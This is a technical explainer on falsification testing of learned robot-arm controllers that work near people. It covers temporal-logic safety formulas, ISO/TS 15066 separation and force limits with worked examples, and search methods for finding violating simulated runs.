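# Simulation-based falsification testing of learned robot controllers near people

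## Robots, people and testing by falsification

Falsification testing is a way to find safety faults in a machine before anyone stands next to it. Engineers define a limit that the machine must stay within, simulate the machine in its surroundings, and run a search program that varies the conditions until a simulated run breaks the limit or the computing budget runs out. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, reviewed the method for self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance, among other uses. Less has been published on robots that work beside people. Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, found relatively few simulation-based studies, most of which dealt with the control software rather than with the robot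 and the person together.

### An arm, a table and a worker

For example, a robot arm might stand beside a table, picking metal parts out of a tray and setting them down in a row. A worker on the other side occasionally reaches in to take a part away or straighten a crooked one. Two cameras cover the table, and a neural network repeatedly uses their images and a written instruction ("place the parts in a row") to choose the arm's next motion.

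A network used in this way is a learned policy, a controller trained to map observations to robot motion. This one takes camera images and a written instruction, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). In a conventional robot program, a safety engineer can find the line that lowers the gripper and read the speed and height. The readable code of a learned policy is mostly a loop that feeds images into the network and passes numbers to the motors. The trained weights, which may number in the millions or billions, determine what the arm does when a sleeve covers half the tray, and nobody can read that behavior from them. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so a policy can be a black box even to the company that trained it and holds every weight. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification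 of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, write that such controllers often lack certification and can make a system behave unpredictably or unsafely.

The worker's protection therefore rests largely on safety functions, such as a protective stop, that are engineered separately and limit the robot whatever the policy commands. In speed and separation monitoring, a laser scanner or similar sensor tracks the worker's approach, and the robot slows or stops so that it does not reach a person while moving. The distances at which it slows or stops must allow for the sensor's delay and the arm's braking time. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but force and pressure must stay below limits for each body region. Manufacturers meet these limits with light or padded arms, speed caps, and joint sensors that stop the arm shortly after it touches something.

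A worker who reaches between the parts every half-minute would keep a separation-monitored arm stopped for much of the day. Huck notes that such close collaboration usually calls for power and force limiting. This method makes the safety analysis harder because, besides whether the arm can touch the worker, engineers need to know which part of the body it touches, how fast the arm is moving, and whether the hand can recoil or is trapped between the gripper and the table.

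### The five parts of a falsification test

The engineers have to state exactly whether the *system under test* is the learned policy alone or the policy together with its safety functions.

The *scenario parameters* are everything the search may vary. At the table these include where the parts lie, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, and when, how fast and with which hand the worker reaches in. In a 2024 version of the same paper, Elimelech and colleagues argued that when a controller has a sensor as rich as a camera, the search should vary a description of the environment and let the simulation produce the sensor readings, rather than vary the images pixel by pixel. They tried the idea on a simulated car whose neural-network controller had to reach the end of a track without hitting randomly scattered obstacles.

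The *simulator* computes what happens for a given choice of parameters. It simulates the physics of the arm and the camera images, and includes a human model, a simulated worker whose movements the search controls.

The *property* is the limit written in a form that a program can check, such as "the arm never touches the worker while it is moving". Engineers often write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A finite run must be able to violate the property. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually happens. A recorded run can refute a safety property like the one above, but it cannot refute a liveness property such as "the arm will eventually finish the row", because the arm might still finish after the recording ends.

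The *search* picks the next parameters to try, usually in the light of how close earlier runs came to breaking the limit.

Corso and colleagues define falsification as finding a sequence of disturbances x for which f(x) ∉ ψ. Here f is the simulator with the system under test inside it, f(x) is the history of states that x produces, and ψ is the property being tested. A run that violates the property is called a counterexample. The search has to choose a whole sequence of disturbances that leads to a violation, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length.

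Huck gives a toy version that can be worked by hand. A robot stands on a grid, a human moves one square at a time, and a sensor monitors some of the squares around the robot. The robot begins to brake when the human enters a monitored square, and braking takes as long as two human steps. A human who walks straight up to the robot spends long enough in the monitored area that the robot has stopped by the time they meet. But a seven-step detour out to the side, forward, and back in crosses the monitored area only once, so the human arrives while the robot is still working. The detour is a counterexample to the rule that nobody may reach a working robot. Huck concedes that anyone would spot this gap on a drawing, but it is much harder to spot when the braking time depends on the arm's pose and speed and the worker can lean over the edge of the scanner's field.

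### Proofs, random tests and benchmarks

Formal verification aims to do more than falsification. It uses a mathematical model of the system to either find a failure or prove that none exists for any disturbance the model allows. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, writes that practitioners turned to lighter methods because industrial systems are often too large and complex for exhaustive analysis. Corso and colleagues describe the same problem with neural networks. Engineers can verify some properties of small networks from their weights, but generally cannot do this for large ones.

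Even a proof that the arm is safe would depend on a model of the task. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that formal guarantees hold only where the stated criteria, state estimates and assumed dynamics represent the task accurately. For example, a proof that assumes a maximum speed for a worker's hand does not apply if the hand moves faster. Falsification also depends on a model, and has the further weakness that it tests only a sample of the behaviours the model allows.

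Random testing draws scenes and human behaviours from stated probabilities, called the test distribution, and counts how many runs fail. The count estimates how often the system would fail under those probabilities. When failures are rare, though, nearly all the computing goes into runs without failures, and Corso and colleagues warn that the approach can become inefficient or even intractable. A guided search tends to find rare failures sooner, but readers of such studies easily overlook that its failure count doesn't estimate how often the system would fail. If a search on the arm finds 40 forbidden contacts in 200 runs, that does not mean the worker faces a one-in-five chance of contact, because the search was steering towards contact throughout. Estimating the probability of failure is a separate task with its own methods, and Corso and colleagues consider it important for acceptance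 and certification.

Benchmarks serve mainly to compare policies. Researchers run each policy on a fixed set of tasks and report how many it completes. According to Wan and colleagues, LIBERO and CALVIN, two simulated suites of manipulation tasks, score each run with a true-or-false check on the final state. An arm that knocked a worker's wrist aside during the task could still pass if the parts ended up in the right place. Even a benchmark that penalised contact would cover only the scenes on its list.

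### The policy alone and the policy with its safety functions

Whether the policy can command a dangerous motion is a separate question from whether the policy and its safety functions together can expose the worker to one. People often treat an answer to either question as an answer to both.

Engineers test the policy alone by switching off the safety functions in the simulator. Suppose the search then finds that a grey sleeve over the tray sends the gripper down at full speed onto the worker's forearm. This is a real fault in the policy, but it does not show that anyone would get hurt, because the scanner might have stopped the robot arm half a metre earlier.

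A robot can also harm someone while following ordinary commands. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) simulated an industrial cell in which the robot repeated a pick-and-place routine. They then introduced flaws by narrowing the scanner's field, shifting the robot so that its elbow joint stuck out into a maintenance bay, and removing a piece of fence. Each change gave a virtual worker some way to reach the robot while it moved, though the robot never departed from its program. A learned policy that copied the routine perfectly would have been just as dangerous in that cell.

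Someone who has to decide whether a worker may stand at the table needs the combined test. Huck therefore counts sensors, tools and fences as part of the system under test. A test of the policy alone is more useful to the people who train it, and it identifies the dangerous commands that the safety functions must catch. It also keeps engineers from assuming that the policy is sound when the combined test finds nothing. The policy may be bad, with the protective stop catching everything until somebody moves the scanner. The stop itself can also do harm if it halts the gripper while it is pressing a hand against the table, a fault that appears only when engineers test the policy and the stop together.

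### Finding a violation and finding none

A counterexample shows that the simulated system has a fault, but not how many other faults there are. Engineers can replay the run to see what went wrong if the system responds in the same way to the same human behaviour, which Huck assumes for conventional robots. If a policy chooses its actions partly at random, they also need a record of its random seed. Falsification methods tend to converge on a single way of failing, as *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) observes. The search that Huck and colleagues built could find only one hazard at a time, so the user had to fix that hazard and start again.

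A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in a 1972 essay that testing can reveal bugs in a program but never establish that there are none. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the essay allowed an exception for a function with finitely many inputs, because a tester can try them all. That exception does not cover the worker's reach, whose timing, speed and direction vary continuously. Huck and colleagues made the options finite by limiting the worker to 30 combined movements, eight to a run, but that still allows about 656 billion sequences, and each of their searches simulated at most 200.

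Corso and colleagues write that a system counts as safe if no failure turns up after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, and that confidence grows with further sampling. Huck and colleagues say that their method cannot give a safety guarantee. The two statements are compatible, but the first depends entirely on what "adequate" means, and for the arm at the table it means meeting at least three conditions.

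A falsification search can miss a hazard that exists. Huck and colleagues deliberately put a hazard in the cell with the protruding elbow joint. Random search found it in 3 of 10 attempts, and two versions of a guided search found it in 8 and 9. Someone who ran the guided search only once could have missed the hazard and reported that the cell had none. Changing the algorithm does not remove the problem. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on systems with AI controllers, and each failed to falsify at least one system that another algorithm could.

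The human model has to be able to do what a worker might do. The virtual worker in the 2020 experiments could walk, turn and bend, but had no moving arms. A fixed cloud of reachable points around the body represented the arms, and Huck and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the kinds of hazard the method can find. The limit would be serious in a scenario where the worker's only action is to reach in.

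The simulator has to resemble the real arm, cameras and table. Huck distinguishes completeness with respect to the model, meaning finding every hazard the model contains, from completeness with respect to the real system. These goals conflict because a model simple enough to search exhaustively leaves out much of reality, while a detailed one has too many states to search fully with ordinary computing resources.

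When these conditions fail, two kinds of error result. A *spurious counterexample* is a violation that occurs in the simulator but would not occur on the real robot, for example because the simulated arm brakes more slowly than the real one or the simulated worker moves in a way no human body can. A *missed hazard* is a violation possible in reality that the simulator or the search does not show. Wan and colleagues describe one form of missed hazard in simulators that generate video of a robot's run. The video shows the task succeeding where the real robot would have failed, which makes the policy look better than it is. Spurious counterexamples waste engineers' time and may lead them to run the arm slower than necessary, while missed hazards put the worker at risk of injury.

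Making the model pessimistic, so that it raises an alarm in every doubtful case, is one way to reduce missed hazards, but it can produce many unconfirmed alarms and still miss some hazards. Huck tried something close to this, searching a coarse model of a robot cell exhaustively and then replaying every flagged sequence in a detailed simulation that stood in for reality. In one scenario the detailed simulation confirmed 13 alarms and failed to confirm 70, although some of the 70 may have been real hazards for which the replay never tried the right movement. In another scenario the virtual worker, reaching for a workpiece, pressed the robot's start button with an elbow and set the arm moving towards the worker's own head and hands. The coarse model missed this hazard because it could not represent an elbow pressing a button, but simulation without the coarse model revealed it.

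## Separation and force limits as temporal-logic formulas

Before a search can start, someone has to translate the rules of a safety standard into formulas. Two engineers can translate the same rule in good faith and still get opposite verdicts on the same simulation run. For industrial robots that share a workspace with people, the main source of rules is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that covers separation, speed, force and pressure. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for integrating robots into workplaces, incorporates part of this specification.

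### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal logic to measured quantities such as distance, speed and force. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* by extending a logic for timed true-or-false events with a mapping from continuous quantities to such events. They also built a prototype that turns each formula into a monitor, a program that checks whether a run violates the formula.

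The smallest piece of a formula is a predicate, an inequality of the form f(x) ≥ 0. If d is the distance between the arm and the worker in metres, then d − 1.09 ≥ 0 is a predicate. Engineers join predicates with "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (written →), and with three temporal operators. Each operator has a time window [a, b], counted in seconds from the present moment:

- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment in the window.
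- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at one moment in the window or more.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, "until": φ₂ holds at some moment in the window, and φ₁ holds at every moment before that.

An operator without a time window covers the whole run. "The gripper stays above the tray until the worker's hand has left it" is an "until" formula. Operators can also be nested. In an example from Maler and Ničković, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300, which requires a G inside an F. The same pattern would express a rule that the arm must stop within 0.4 seconds of an alarm and then stand still for two seconds.

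### Robustness values

A true-or-false verdict is the same for a worker who passes the arm one centimetre outside the limit and one who passes three metres away. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give an example of two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units of falling below −10. Both do, but one barely exceeds 10, and a little noise makes it fail. They measure how large a disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes, and give recursive rules for computing a number that never overstates this tolerance. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, state such rules for STL. These rules produce the robustness value ρ, which is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it.

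| Formula | Robustness value at the present moment |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| φ₁ → φ₂ | the larger of −ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) in the window |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | for each moment in the window, the smaller of ρ(φ₂) then and the lowest ρ(φ₁) before it; the largest of these results |

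"Always" joins the conditions at each point in time with "and", while "eventually" joins them with "or". To score "x stays above 3 for 2.1 seconds", *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) subtracts 3 from every sample in the window and takes the smallest result. Whether a score of exactly zero satisfies the formula is a matter of convention, and Donzé and Maler count it as satisfied.

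### The protective separation distance

In speed and separation monitoring, the central quantity is the protective separation distance. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, quote the specification's definition, which is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any moving hazardous part of the robot. ISO/TS 15066 computes it as a sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

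The sum assumes that the worker walks straight at the arm while the arm moves towards the worker. The control system takes a reaction time T_r to apply the brakes, and the arm then takes a time T_s to stop. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, write the first three terms as integrals of speed over these periods. If speeds stay constant until braking starts, the integrals reduce to products.

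For the arm at the table, let the reaction time be 0.1 seconds, the stopping time 0.3 seconds and the arm's speed 1 m/s. The worker walks at 1.6 m/s, the default in the specification when no sensor measures the person's speed.

| Term | Meaning | Worked value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | how far the worker walks during reaction and braking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | how far the arm travels before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
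| S_s | how far the arm travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, plus the position errors for the worker and the arm | 0.20 m |
| S_p | protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

The braking distance of 0.15 metres assumes steady deceleration, with the arm averaging 0.5 m/s for 0.3 seconds. The worker's walking accounts for more than half of the total, so a faster stop shortens the distance more than a more accurate sensor does. Svarny and colleagues got 1.17 metres for a KUKA arm moving at 1 m/s, with a stopping time of 0.43 seconds and almost no allowances. The worker's walking made up 0.85 metres of that.

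Published values should be checked before they are used in a formula. In *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021) calculate a separation distance of only 0.236 metres for another arm, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. They assume a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.05 metres. But an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, five times as far. With steady braking, the assumed stopping time and distance are consistent only with a speed of about 1 m/s.

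### One run under three formulas

Suppose the simulator records the distance between arm and worker every tenth of a second and gets 1.30, 1.12 and 1.02 metres. An engineer might write the rule as "the worker is never closer than this while the arm is moving":

G (moving → d ≥ 1.09)

The margins are 0.21, 0.03 and −0.07 metres. "Always" takes the smallest, so the run violates this *distance formula* by 0.07 metres. Another engineer might write "if the worker comes closer, the arm has stopped within 0.4 seconds", where 0.4 seconds is the reaction time plus the stopping time:

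G (d < 1.09 → F[0,0.4] stopped)

The same three distances satisfy this *stopping formula* if the arm stands still by the deadline.

The wording of the rule supports both readings, since Svarny and colleagues write that the robot must maintain the distance at all times and also that it stops when the distance falls below the limit. I find the derivation of the sum more helpful, because it assumes that the gap keeps shrinking after the alarm. If the arm reacts at exactly 1.09 metres while the worker keeps walking, the gap closes by 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, leaving the two 0.20 metres apart. The protective stop has worked as designed, but the distance formula counts it as a violation, so a search using that formula on a robot that starts to brake at 1.09 metres would report many successful stops as failures.

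The stopping formula also has a gap, because it doesn't limit how close the arm gets to the worker after the alarm. If the worker steps out from behind a shelf 0.3 metres from the arm, the arm can hit the worker and still stop within 0.4 seconds. Engineers who use this formula should pair it with one that forbids contact while the arm is moving.

A robot that adjusts its speed continuously needs another formula. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, write the sum in terms of the robot's speed towards the person and solve for that speed, which gives a speed limit for every distance. With the numbers above, the limit at 1.02 metres is 0.92 m/s. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would need only 0.69 metres of separation. The corresponding *speed formula* requires the arm never to exceed the limit for its current distance.

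Two versions of the run show how much depends on the choice. In both, the recorded distances are 1.30, 1.12 and 1.02 metres.

| What the arm does | Distance formula | Stopping formula | Speed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still moves at 1 m/s at 1.02 m, then stops within 0.4 s | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Has slowed to 0.90 m/s at 1.02 m, then carries on past the worker, who stands still and stays 1.02 m away | violated | violated | satisfied |

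A report that an arm "violated the separation limit" means little without the formula for that limit. The engineers should choose the formula before the search starts, based on whether the robot is supposed to keep its distance by stopping at a fixed threshold or by slowing as the worker approaches.

### Force and pressure limits

For power and force limiting, the formulas need separate bounds for a transient contact, from which the body part can recoil, and a lasting contact, in which the arm keeps pressing or traps it. For a body region b with contact pressure p_b, engineers can write:

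G (p_b ≤ P_transient,b)

G F[0,τ] (p_b ≤ P_lasting,b)

The first formula caps the peak pressure. The second requires that, from every moment of the run, the pressure is at or below the lower bound for lasting contact at some point within the next τ seconds, where τ is the longest a contact may last and still count as transient. A matching pair limits the force. The whole requirement joins these formulas with "and" over all the body regions in the specification's table, so the simulator has to report which region the arm touched, not just one total contact force for the whole body.

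Svarny and colleagues calculate force and speed limits for contact with the chest. They use the specification's transient pressure limit of 2.4 million pascals and assume that the arm presses on at least one square centimetre, which gives a force limit of 240 newtons. A simulated impact with a peak pressure of 2.6 million pascals would violate the transient formula by 0.2 million pascals. They also convert the force limit into a speed limit. Assuming a mass of 40 kilograms for the body and about 12 for the arm, and a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, they find that the arm may move at up to 0.50 m/s relative to the person. They set the arm's speed to 0.42 m/s.

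This conversion lets a simulator without a contact model check speed instead of pressure, but the check is valid only if the conversion's assumptions hold. If the gripper holds a part with a sharp edge, the contact area may be far below one square centimetre, and an arm at 0.42 m/s could exceed the pressure limit while satisfying the speed formula.

The rule for the head is stricter. Svarny and colleagues read the specification as forbidding any contact with the head that carries energy. The resulting formula has no pressure term and states that at all times, if the arm is touching the head, the arm is not moving.

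Real installations may mix the two modes. In the fastest collaborative setting that Svarny and colleagues tried, the arm slowed when any tracked part of the worker's upper body came within 1.33 metres, and stopped only when the head came within 0.60 metres (both distances are before correcting for body-part size). If a search applied the distance formula to the worker's hands in such a cell, it would report a violation at nearly every reach, even though the designers allow hands that close to a slow arm.

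### Where formulas go wrong

Suppose one formula requires that the head stays at least 0.60 metres from the moving arm *and* that the force on the chest stays below 240 newtons. A run leaves margins of 0.03 metres and 5 newtons. The rule for "and" takes the smaller number, 0.03, so the force doesn't affect the value until its margin drops below 0.03 newtons. The search will therefore try to reduce the head's distance from the arm and ignore the force on the chest. With the distance in millimetres, the margins become 30 and 5, and the search will try to increase the force instead. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.05 and 0.02, which don't depend on the units. But this treats five percent of the distance limit as equivalent to five percent of the force limit, which has no physical justification. Giving each requirement its own formula and search avoids the problem but takes more simulation.

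A single rule can also mix units. If "stopped" means a speed of at most 0.01 m/s, the successful stop in the example above gets a robustness value of 0.01, which is the speed tolerance and doesn't measure how close the worker came.

The minimum reflects only the worst moment of the worst requirement. A run in which a worker is 0.07 metres too close for a tenth of a second gets the same value as one in which this lasts a minute. A run that breaks four limits can score the same as a run that breaks one. Engineers can recover this information by logging each formula's value separately, along with how long each violation lasted.

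The robustness value also doesn't measure how close a signal came to missing a deadline. Donzé and Maler show three signals that satisfy an "eventually" formula with the same robustness value, although one is positive for much of the window and another almost misses the deadline. The stopping formula likewise gives the same value to an arm that stops after 0.05 seconds and one that stops after 0.39 seconds. Donzé and Maler propose a second measure, time robustness, which is the amount by which events can shift in time before the verdict changes. It would be 0.35 seconds for the first arm and 0.01 seconds for the second, and it is the more useful measure for a protective stop.

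The lasting-contact formula can also hold while a hand stays trapped. If an arm presses a hand against the table and shakes slightly, the pressure may dip below the bound for a millisecond every so often, and each dip satisfies "eventually". To prevent this, engineers can require the pressure to stay below the bound for some time after it drops.

Simulators record samples, and a violation can fall between two of them. *RTAMT* (2020), a tool that generates STL monitors, handles continuous time by assuming that each quantity keeps its last value until the next sample. Fainekos and Pappas show that a verdict on samples also holds for the continuous motion under certain conditions, one of which is that the quantity cannot change by more than the margin between samples. In the worked run, the gap between arm and worker can change at up to 2.6 m/s, so the distance could have dipped to 1.08 metres,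 just under the limit, and recovered between the samples of 1.30 and 1.12 metres. Sampling a hundred times a second would make such a dip very unlikely to matter.

Forces change much faster than distances. If the chest behaves like a spring, as the calculation by Svarny and colleagues assumes, an impact at their limit lasts about 0.06 seconds from touch to release. A monitor that reads the force once per control step, ten times a second, can miss the entire impact and record zero force. The monitor should therefore read the force at every physics step, or the simulator should store the peak force since the last reading.

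A formula that forbids all contact is also violated when a worker rests a hand on a parked arm, and a search that controls the worker's movements will find this harmless case almost at once. A separation formula can exclude it by applying only while the robot is moving. For force, it is better to apply the formula when the arm has moved at some point since the contact began. This still excludes the hand on the parked arm, but it covers a hand trapped against the table by an arm that has stopped, which the condition "while moving" would miss. Checking for earlier movement requires operators that look back in time, which *RTAMT* supports.

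Engineers also have to say which distance d stands for. Svarny and colleagues tracked points on the worker's body, such as the nose and wrists, and added a radius for the flesh around each point. That raised the limit between nose and gripper from 1.17 to 1.28 metres, and between wrist and gripper to 1.33 metres. Applying 1.17 metres directly to the tracked points would let the worker and gripper come 11 to 16 centimetres too close.

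A simulator also provides the true distance, while the robot has only its sensor readings. With the full allowed sensor error of 0.20 metres, a robot that correctly reacts at a measured distance of 1.09 metres may be 0.89 metres from the worker. If the stopping formula uses the true distance with a threshold of 1.09 metres, some correct stops will count as late and produce spurious counterexamples. Using the measured distance is riskier, because a robot whose sensor never detects the worker would get a perfect score.

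### Yes-or-no monitors

Some researchers use a simpler logic that has no robustness values. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for manipulation policies, uses finite-trace linear temporal logic (LTLf) for its requirements. LTLf formulas describe finite sequences of steps. The basic statements, such as "the gripper is in the tray", are either true or false at each step. The operators include "always", "eventually" and "until" without time windows, and "next", which refers to the following step.

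A program translates each formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as it reads the run. One state means "violated", and the automaton can never leave it. The monitor therefore reports the status of each requirement after every step, and the log records which one failed and when. Peng and colleagues' monitor doesn't intervene, so the policy continues after a violation and may still complete its task.

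This logic is well suited to rules about order. The rule "The arm does not enter the worker's half of the table until the worker has stepped back" needs a "weak until", which also holds if the worker never steps back and the arm never enters. Peng and colleagues use only "always" and "weak until", so every violation happens at a definite step.

Deadlines are more awkward because they have to be converted to steps. At a hundred steps per second, "stopped within 0.4 seconds" becomes "stopped within 40 steps", and anyone who changes the simulator's step size has to rewrite the formula. In LTLf, "eventually stopped" is also false if the recording ends before the arm stops, so a run cut short just after the worker crosses the threshold counts as a violation even if the arm would have stopped in time. Short recordings are a problem in STL too, since a monitor can't evaluate the stopping formula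 until 0.4 seconds after the crossing.

Engineers must also decide how to treat violations present at the start of a run. Peng and colleagues do not count a violation against a policy if it existed before the robot touched anything. With a simulated worker, the search could place the person half a metre from a moving arm at time zero. Engineers must either forbid such starts or accept the trivial counterexamples that result.

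STL helps a search mainly by distinguishing between runs that pass. Suppose the worker's closest approach is 1.30 metres in one run and 1.10 in another. A yes-or-no monitor for "never closer than 1.09 metres" labels both as safe, which gives a search no basis for choosing between them, so it can find its first violation only by chance. STL scores the runs 0.21 and 0.01, so the search can try variations on the second, which came closer to violating the limit.

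Some methods also need the gradient of the robustness value, which changes abruptly at corners in the minimum and maximum. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which uses STL to steer a robot arm, replaces both with smooth approximations. However, *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) points out that smoothing can make a violated formula appear satisfied. For example, if a run has fifty samples with a margin of 0.03 metres and one with a margin of −0.07, the exact minimum is −0.07, but the approximation in *STeP*, at the sharpness used there, gives about +0.001. *Video2STL* uses a smooth version that preserves the sign. A simpler precaution for falsification is to search with the smooth value and compute the recorded verdict with the exact one.

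A rule written in STL does not always produce a useful robustness value. If the simulator outputs only whether a hand is in the tray, the robustness takes just two values and guides the search no better than an automaton would. The engineers would have to replace that signal with a measurement, such as the distance from the hand to the tray's edge.

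## How the search for a violation works

With a robustness value for every run, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, the search tries to find

x* = arg min c(x)

where x holds the scenario parameters and c(x) is a cost that falls as the simulated run gets less safe. The robustness value is a natural choice of cost. Any run with a negative value is a counterexample, so the search can stop well before it reaches the true minimum.

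The search program treats the simulator as a black box. It sends in parameters and gets back a number, but no gradient showing which change would lower that number. There are usually also many local minima. For example, a worker leaning in from the left might get within five centimetres of the limit, with every small change of posture increasing the distance, while a reach from the right would break the limit.

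When a property mixes units, one quantity can dominate the robustness value. For such properties, Corso and colleagues describe a method that scores each quantity separately. It chooses which score to lower next with a bandit algorithm, which shifts effort towards options that have worked well so far.

### Random sampling, direct search and evolution

Random sampling ignores the scores of earlier runs. If violations fill one percent of the scenario space, 100 random runs miss them all 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 runs miss them all 5 percent of the time. If violations fill a hundredth of a percent, 10,000 runs miss them all 37 percent of the time. Random sampling is still the right baseline, because it can't get stuck in one part of the scenario space, and a guided search that finds no more violations in the same number of runs has no advantage over it.

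Direct search modifies scenarios that have already scored well. The Nelder–Mead method keeps one more scenario than there are parameters. With two parameters, the three scenarios form a triangle, and the method repeatedly replaces the worst one with a point on the far side of the other two. It can settle in a local minimum, so falsification tools use a version with restarts.

Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current scenario and always keeps the change if it lowers the objective. If the change raises the objective by Δ, the search keeps it with probability exp(−βΔ). With β at 20 per metre, the search accepts a scenario that is 0.05 metres worse 37 percent of the time, and one that is 0.20 metres worse only 2 percent of the time. Accepting some worse scenarios lets the search leave a shallow local minimum.

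Evolutionary methods keep a population of scenarios. They might combine the entry time of one low-scoring scenario with the hand speed of another (crossover), then change the result slightly at random (mutation). A popular variant, CMA-ES, draws each batch from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts towards the lowest-scoring scenarios and stretches in the directions that worked. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) used gradient-free search to deform the shapes of objects until learned policies for grasping, insertion and drawer opening failed, and checked the grasping and insertion failures on real robots.

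These methods need very little from the simulator, but they treat a whole run as one list of numbers. If the search sets a hand's acceleration in three directions ten times a second, a ten-second run has 300 parameters. Corso and colleagues note that the search space grows exponentially with the length of the run.

### A surrogate model that picks the next run

When each simulation takes minutes, it is worth choosing the next one carefully. Bayesian optimisation guides the choice with a surrogate, a statistical model that is fitted to the scores so far and takes little compute to evaluate. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives every untried scenario a predicted score and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the scenarios already tried.

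At the table, suppose the search varies when the worker's hand enters, from 0 to 4 seconds after the arm starts its cycle, and how fast the hand moves, from 0.4 to 2.4 m/s. The property is that the hand never comes within 0.10 metres of the moving gripper. Three runs give these results:

| Hand enters at | Hand speed | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.8 m/s | 0.42 m |
| 3.0 s | 0.8 m/s | 0.36 m |
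| 2.0 s | 2.0 m/s | 0.12 m |

Before using these results, the surrogate predicts 0.30 metres everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Both parameters are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the model assumes that two scenarios a distance r apart have a correlation of exp(−r²/0.18). Fitting it to the three runs gives the following predictions for four untried scenarios:

| Candidate | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Prediction minus one standard deviation |
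|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s, 2.0 m/s | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 3.0 s, 2.0 m/s | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 s, 2.0 m/s | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 4.0 s, 2.3 m/s | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A common rule, the lower confidence bound, picks the candidate with the smallest number in the last column, which here is a fast reach at 3.0 seconds. The first candidate has the lowest prediction, but it is so close to an earlier run that the model predicts almost the same result. Subtracting two standard deviations would have favoured the last candidate, in the unexplored corner. The number of standard deviations subtracted therefore controls how far the search moves from scenarios already tested.

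Suppose the chosen run returns 0.25 metres, which is safer than predicted. After the update, the reach at 1.0 seconds has the lowest bound of the four, at 0.02, so the search simulates it next. A real search would compare thousands of candidates at each step, which takes little computing time compared with a simulation.

Gaussian processes work well with few parameters and noisy scores, but poorly with many parameters or many runs. Corso and colleagues describe two remedies. One fits a model to the whole space and separate models to promising regions, and the other projects the parameters onto fewer dimensions.

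### Tree search and learned adversaries

Tree search builds the worker's behaviour one action at a time. Each branch is an action, such as a step forward or a lean to the left, and sequences that begin with the same actions share the first part of their path. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new action there, finishes the run with random actions and uses the result to update every branch on the path.

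At each fork, it picks the action a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

where Q is the average reward after taking that action, N(s) is the number of visits to the fork, N(s,a) is the number of times the program has tried the action, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a fork 100 times. "Reach forward", tried 60 times with an average reward of 0.80, scores 1.08. "Lean left", tried 5 times with an average of 0.30, scores 1.26 and gets the next run. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, moved simulated workers around robot cells with this kind of search.

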